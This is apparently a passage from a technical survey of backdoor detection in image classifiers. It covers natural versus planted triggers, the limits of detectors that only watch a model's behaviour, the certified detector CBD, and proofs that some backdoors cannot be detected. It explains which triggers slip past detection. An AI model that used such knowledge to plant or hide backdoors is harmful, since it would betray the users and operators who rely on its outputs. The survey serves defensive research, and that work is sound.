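The evaluators then searched for natural triggers directly, in the traffic-sign models of the September 2022 round. For each model, they optimised a patch to make it misclassify pictures of one randomly chosen sign in a consistent way. They placed some patches in the corner of the picture and others on the sign. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, about the same as the planted polygon triggers.

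The largest corner patches, 48 pixels wide in a 256-by-256 image, had high success rates on nearly all models. They were big enough for the network to treat them as the main sign. Patches 16 pixels wide typically succeeded less than 20% of the time, although a few did much better. Small patches worked better on average on the sign than in the corner.

Clean and backdoored models responded similarly to most patches. The main difference was that small patches on the sign sometimes had very high success rates in backdoored models, often because the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. Among patches with success rates above 80% that were optimised for a sign the planted trigger also affected, 73% led to the same wrong class as the planted trigger. Excluding the rediscovered triggers, the two groups of models had similar success rates.

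Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers of this kind are weaker than planted ones, which almost always worked, and that they didn't distort the programme's scores. No small patch on a sign exceeded 80% unless it shared a source or target class with a planted trigger. (Their own sentence about this limit says the opposite, but it contradicts their earlier results and is probably a slip.)

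Tao and colleagues found much stronger natural patches, and several differences between the studies could explain this. TrojAI's networks had some protection against adversarial examples. The evaluators also applied effects such as rain and fog after adding the patch, which made it harder for the patch to work. They attacked one randomly chosen sign per attempt, whereas Tao and colleagues reported the best of several target classes. The prevalence of natural triggers therefore depends on how the trainer built the model and how hard the tester searches.

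### Can a model's behaviour show that someone attacked it?

Natural triggers lead to a general argument about detectors that observe only how a model behaves:

1. Such a detector must give the same verdict on two models that behave identically, even if an attacker trained one and an honest trainer the other.
2. Some clean models respond to small patterns as backdoored models do.
3. Therefore, no such detector can always tell clean and backdoored models apart.

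By definition, a detector can't use information it doesn't receive. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how similarly clean and backdoored models behave. Tao and colleagues' experiments show a resemblance, but a more sensitive detector might still find a difference, for example if planted triggers usually work more reliably. The strict conclusion requires at least one backdoored model that behaves exactly like a clean one.

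A clean network and a backdoored one can, in principle, be identical. Suppose a photo agency puts a yellow watermark on many of its truck pictures, and a network trained on them learns to answer "truck" whenever it sees the watermark. An attacker could create the same training set by adding the watermark to ordinary truck pictures. If both trainers use the same settings and random starting weights, they will produce the same network, and even a detector that reads the weights cannot tell which copy came from the attacker.

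In a related argument, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that even a defender who holds the training data can't distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without knowing or assuming something about the structure of the data. The paper proves guarantees for its own method by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. A buyer without the training data can't use this method, but MM-BD makes a similar assumption when it treats the class with an unusually large margin as the target. A strong natural feature, such as the agency's watermark, can violate either assumption.

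#### How much the overlap costs

A detector can be useful without being right about every model. Let $P(A)$ be the share of clean models whose behaviour falls in some set $A$, and $Q(A)$ the share of backdoored models for which it does. If a detector flags exactly the models in $A$, its true positive rate is $Q(A)$ and its false positive rate is $P(A)$. Every detector of this kind therefore satisfies

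$$\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate} \;\le\; \max_A \big[\,Q(A) - P(A)\,\big].$$

Suppose 80% of clean models have no small trigger, 15% have one that works sometimes and 5% have one that works nearly always. For backdoored models, the shares are 0%, 10% and 90%. A detector that flags only models whose trigger works nearly always has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, a difference of 85 points. If it also flags models whose trigger works sometimes, it finds every backdoored model, but its false positive rate rises to 20%. No rule based only on these three types of behaviour can achieve a difference of more than 85 points.

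A better detector can raise this limit by measuring something that separates the two groups more clearly. The pairwise search takes a small step in this direction by correcting for classes that the model already confuses. Detectors that read the weights may also find traces of training that don't show in the model's behaviour, which might help explain their high scores in TrojAI.

#### Rejecting both kinds of model

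A user might argue that any model with a small working trigger should be rejected, whether the trigger is natural or planted. Tao and colleagues support this view, arguing that attackers can exploit natural triggers just as well as planted ones and can find one with only a copy of the model and a few pictures.

If the goal is to decide whether a model is unsafe, flagging a clean model because it has a strong natural trigger is not a mistake. A passenger in a self-driving car is in equal danger whether the sticker on a stop sign exploits a planted trigger or a natural one.

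But a user who applies the rule strictly may reject every model, since all 56 models in Tao and colleagues' study had at least one natural trigger. The user has to either decide how small and reliable a trigger must be to justify rejection, or repair the model. Tao and colleagues repaired a CIFAR-10 classifier by retraining it on pictures with patches their search had found. The success rate of natural patches fell from 95% to 27%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. The repair did less against colour filters, whose success rate fell from 48% to 36%.

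Planted triggers are also more convenient for an attacker than natural ones. The attacker can choose an inconspicuous object, such as a Post-it note, and knows what the trigger is without seeing the finished model. With a natural trigger, the attacker has to use whatever pattern the search returns. An attacker without a copy of the model may still find a natural trigger by searching another network trained on the same data, because these triggers often work across such networks.

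Rejecting both kinds of model doesn't show whether a model was attacked. A buyer needs to know this to decide whether to trust the supplier's other models, and a website needs to know before banning the person who uploaded the model. An honest trainer who used data from strangers would also want to know whether someone had tampered with it. A working trigger is a reason to investigate, but determining whether there was an attack requires evidence about how the trainer collected the data and trained the model.

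### A detector with guarantees

The error rates of the detectors described so far were measured in experiments and may not hold for new models. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) introduced CBD, which they describe as the first certified backdoor detector. It has an upper bound on false alarms and is guaranteed to detect a backdoor when a certain condition is met. The defender needs the model's outputs, a small clean dataset and clean reference models trained on that dataset.

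#### Adding noise to clean pictures

CBD adds random noise to clean pictures and counts how often the model predicts each class. For example, a trigger might make a model classify pictures as "truck". If the trigger is robust, the model still predicts "truck" when noise is added to a frog picture with the trigger. If the trigger is also small, the frog pictures with and without it are similar, so some noisy copies of the clean picture resemble noisy copies of the one with the trigger, and the model labels them "truck" too. The same happens with horses, ships and birds, which makes "truck" unusually common overall.

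For a picture $x$, let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that the model outputs class $k$ after the defender adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. The defender takes one correctly classified picture $x_j$ from each of the $K$ classes and calculates

$$s = \max_k \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_k(x_j).$$

Xiang and colleagues call $s$ the local dominant probability. In a four-class model that classifies every noisy picture correctly, each class receives a quarter of the predictions, so $s$ is 0.25. If a backdoor for the fourth class makes the model assign 40% of the noisy pictures from each of the other three classes to it, the average for the fourth class is $(0.4+0.4+0.4+1)/4 = 0.55$.

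A surplus of training pictures for one class might also raise $s$, because it can raise the maximum margin. To check this, Xiang and colleagues trained 20 clean models on equal numbers of house-number pictures per digit, and 20 with about two and a half times as many pictures of one digit. The average score was 0.445 for the balanced models and 0.429 for the unbalanced ones, so a surplus of this size had no visible effect.

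#### A threshold from reference models

CBD doesn't assume that scores follow a Gamma or any other particular distribution. It uses conformal prediction, which compares the suspect model's rank with those of the reference models. If $c$ of the $N$ reference models have a lower score than the suspect model, the conformal p-value is

$$q = 1 - \frac{1 + c}{N + 1} .$$

CBD flags the model if $q$ is at most 0.05. With 100 reference models, this means the suspect model's score must be higher than the scores of at least 95 of them.

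Reference models trained on a small clean set are less accurate than a purchased model, and some of them have very high scores. These raise the threshold and make backdoors harder to detect. CBD therefore lets the defender treat the $m$ highest reference scores as outliers:

$$q_m = 1 - \frac{1 + \min(c,\, N-m)}{N-m+1} .$$

With $m = 20$, the suspect model has to beat only 76 of the 100 reference models.

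The bound on false alarms requires one assumption, that clean models of the kind under test don't tend to score higher than the reference models. This held in all four datasets that Xiang and colleagues tested. The bound is a probability distribution because the reference models are themselves a random sample. With $l$ for $0.05\,(N-m+1)$ rounded down, the false positive rate tends to be no higher than a random number from the distribution

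$$\text{Beta}(m+l+1,\; N-m-l).$$

For 100 reference models and no outliers, this distribution has a mean of 5.9%, and there is a 95% probability that the false positive rate is below about 10%. Treating 20 scores as outliers raises these figures to 25% and about 32%, so it lowers the threshold but makes the guarantee much weaker. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, CBD flagged no clean models when no scores were treated as outliers and 25% of them when 20 were. On traffic signs and house numbers, it flagged none in either case.

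Reducing the number of reference models also weakens the guarantee. In tests that treated 20% of the scores as outliers, detection with ten reference models found nearly as many backdoors as with 100. But with ten models and no outliers, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false positive rate is about 26%.

#### When detection is certain

Whether CBD is certain to detect a backdoor depends on the trigger's size and robustness. Let $\Delta$ be the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the $K$ pictures, measured by the L2 norm. Let $\pi$ be the trigger's robustness, the lowest probability, across the same pictures, that the model still outputs the target class when the defender adds noise to a picture with the trigger. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, the model must assign at least a share

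$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

of each clean picture's noisy copies to the target class. This is a worst-case bound. It holds however the network divides pictures among the classes, because normal distributions whose centres are only $\Delta$ apart overlap by a known amount.

If every picture gives the target class at least this share, the average $s$ can't be lower. CBD is therefore certain to flag the model if the share is above the threshold $S$ set by the reference models, which is equivalent to

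$$\Delta < \sigma\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \Phi^{-1}(S)\big).$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 and $S$ is 0.6. If the trigger still works on 95% of the noisy copies, CBD is certain to detect any trigger with a norm below 1.39. At 70%, the limit falls to 0.27, and below 60% there is no guarantee for a trigger of any size. In practice, Xiang and colleagues estimate the probabilities from 1,024 noisy copies of each picture, so estimation error could still change the result in a borderline case.

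A buyer can't check whether an unknown trigger meets the condition. But if CBD passes a model, the model has no trigger that meets it on the pictures used in the test. The proof uses only the model's behaviour, so the guarantee covers natural triggers as well as planted ones. CBD is therefore just as certain to flag a clean model that has a sufficiently small and robust natural trigger.

#### Guaranteed and measured detection rates

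For the main test, Xiang and colleagues trained 50 backdoored models per dataset, each with its own random additive trigger. They kept only models in which the trigger worked at least 90% of the time. The table shows how many backdoors met the condition and how many CBD detected.

| Dataset | Norm up to 0.75: guaranteed | Detected | Norm 0.75 to 1.5: guaranteed | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 98% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
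| House numbers | 84% | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 40% | 72% | 28% | 84% |

For the smaller triggers, the false positive rates were 0%, 0%, 6% and 10%, in the same order. The detection rates are the best that Xiang and colleagues obtained over a range of noise levels and outlier settings. They could compare these settings because they knew which models had a backdoor. In the test with smaller triggers, CBD detected every backdoor that met the condition.

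They also tested three common triggers, this time choosing the noise level from the reference models alone, as a buyer would have to do. The table shows the detection rate without outliers, with the guaranteed share in brackets. Each cell covers 20 models.

| Trigger | Traffic signs | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 75% (5%) | 75% (45%) | 50% (5%) |
| Chessboard | 95% (80%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (90%) |
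| Blended noise | 80% (20%) | 80% (75%) | 45% (30%) |

CBD's average detection rate here was 77%, with no false alarms. K-Arm detected 83% with its threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, and Neural Cleanse detected 68% but flagged 20% to 40% of clean models. CBD is competitive, but its guarantee covers few of the patches, which are the oldest and simplest triggers. A patch changes few pixels but can change each one a lot. For example, turning a 2-by-2 block of black pixels white is a change with norm $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5.

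#### Backdoors outside the condition

The guarantee doesn't cover triggers that make large changes, such as adding sunglasses or rotating the picture, or triggers that noise disrupts. Xiang and colleagues say that CBD can neither certify nor detect *WaNet*'s warps because noise disrupts them.

They argue that fragile triggers are less of a threat because a user can disable them by classifying many noisy copies of each picture and taking the most common answer. When they did this with 1,024 copies per picture, the warps' success rate fell quickly as the noise increased, while accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. However, this only protects users who do it for every picture in everyday use, and it takes about a thousand times as much computation.

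Backdoors with a single source class also fall outside the condition, because the robustness $\pi$ is the lowest value over pictures from all classes, and a trigger meant only for automobiles may have no effect on a picture of a frog. Xiang and colleagues exclude models with several triggers or several target classes from their analysis.

### Theoretical limits on detection

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights. A test is efficient if its running time doesn't grow too fast with the size of the problem. Under these assumptions, no efficient detector can be certain to find every possible backdoor. The result concerns what a trainer could do deliberately,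 so it doesn't imply that ordinary backdoors made by poisoning the training data are undetectable. It also doesn't contradict CBD's guarantee, which covers only small, robust triggers.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, cite this result as their reason for studying a different task, in which the defender receives a model and one input and must decide whether that input activates a backdoor.

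They define the task as a game. The attacker chooses a function $f$ that labels inputs 0 or 1, and a distribution $D$ of inputs. Chance then picks a trigger $x^*$ from $D$. The attacker replaces $f$ with a function $f^*$ that gives the wrong label on the trigger but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs:

$$f^*(x^*) \ne f(x^*), \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}\big(f^*(x) \ne f(x)\big) \le \varepsilon .$$

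The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension, a measure of the class's flexibility, is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. For a VC dimension of one million, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a million. The defender predicts the given input's label from the model's labels on other random inputs, repeats this several times, and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the model's label.

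A defender with limited computing power can still win for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the much larger class of all circuits of reasonable size.

#### Why a test for single inputs doesn't settle the question

An example adapted from their paper shows how much the defender gains from having the input. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, and that all inputs are equally likely. The original function outputs 1 on input $a$, and the backdoored function outputs 1 on the trigger $x^*$ instead. A defender who receives a function and an input can check the output, which is 1 for the backdoored function with its trigger and almost always 0 for the original function with a random input.

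A defender who receives only the function, such as a buyer who has only the finished model, can't tell whether it is the original or the backdoored version, because both output 1 on one randomly placed input. A defence may therefore work perfectly on single inputs even when no test of the whole model can do better than guessing.

Christiano and colleagues point out that checking inputs as they arrive is enough if the attacker has only one chance to modify the model. But this doesn't help a developer who has to approve the model before using it. The developer could check possible triggers in advance, but there are far too many to check them all.
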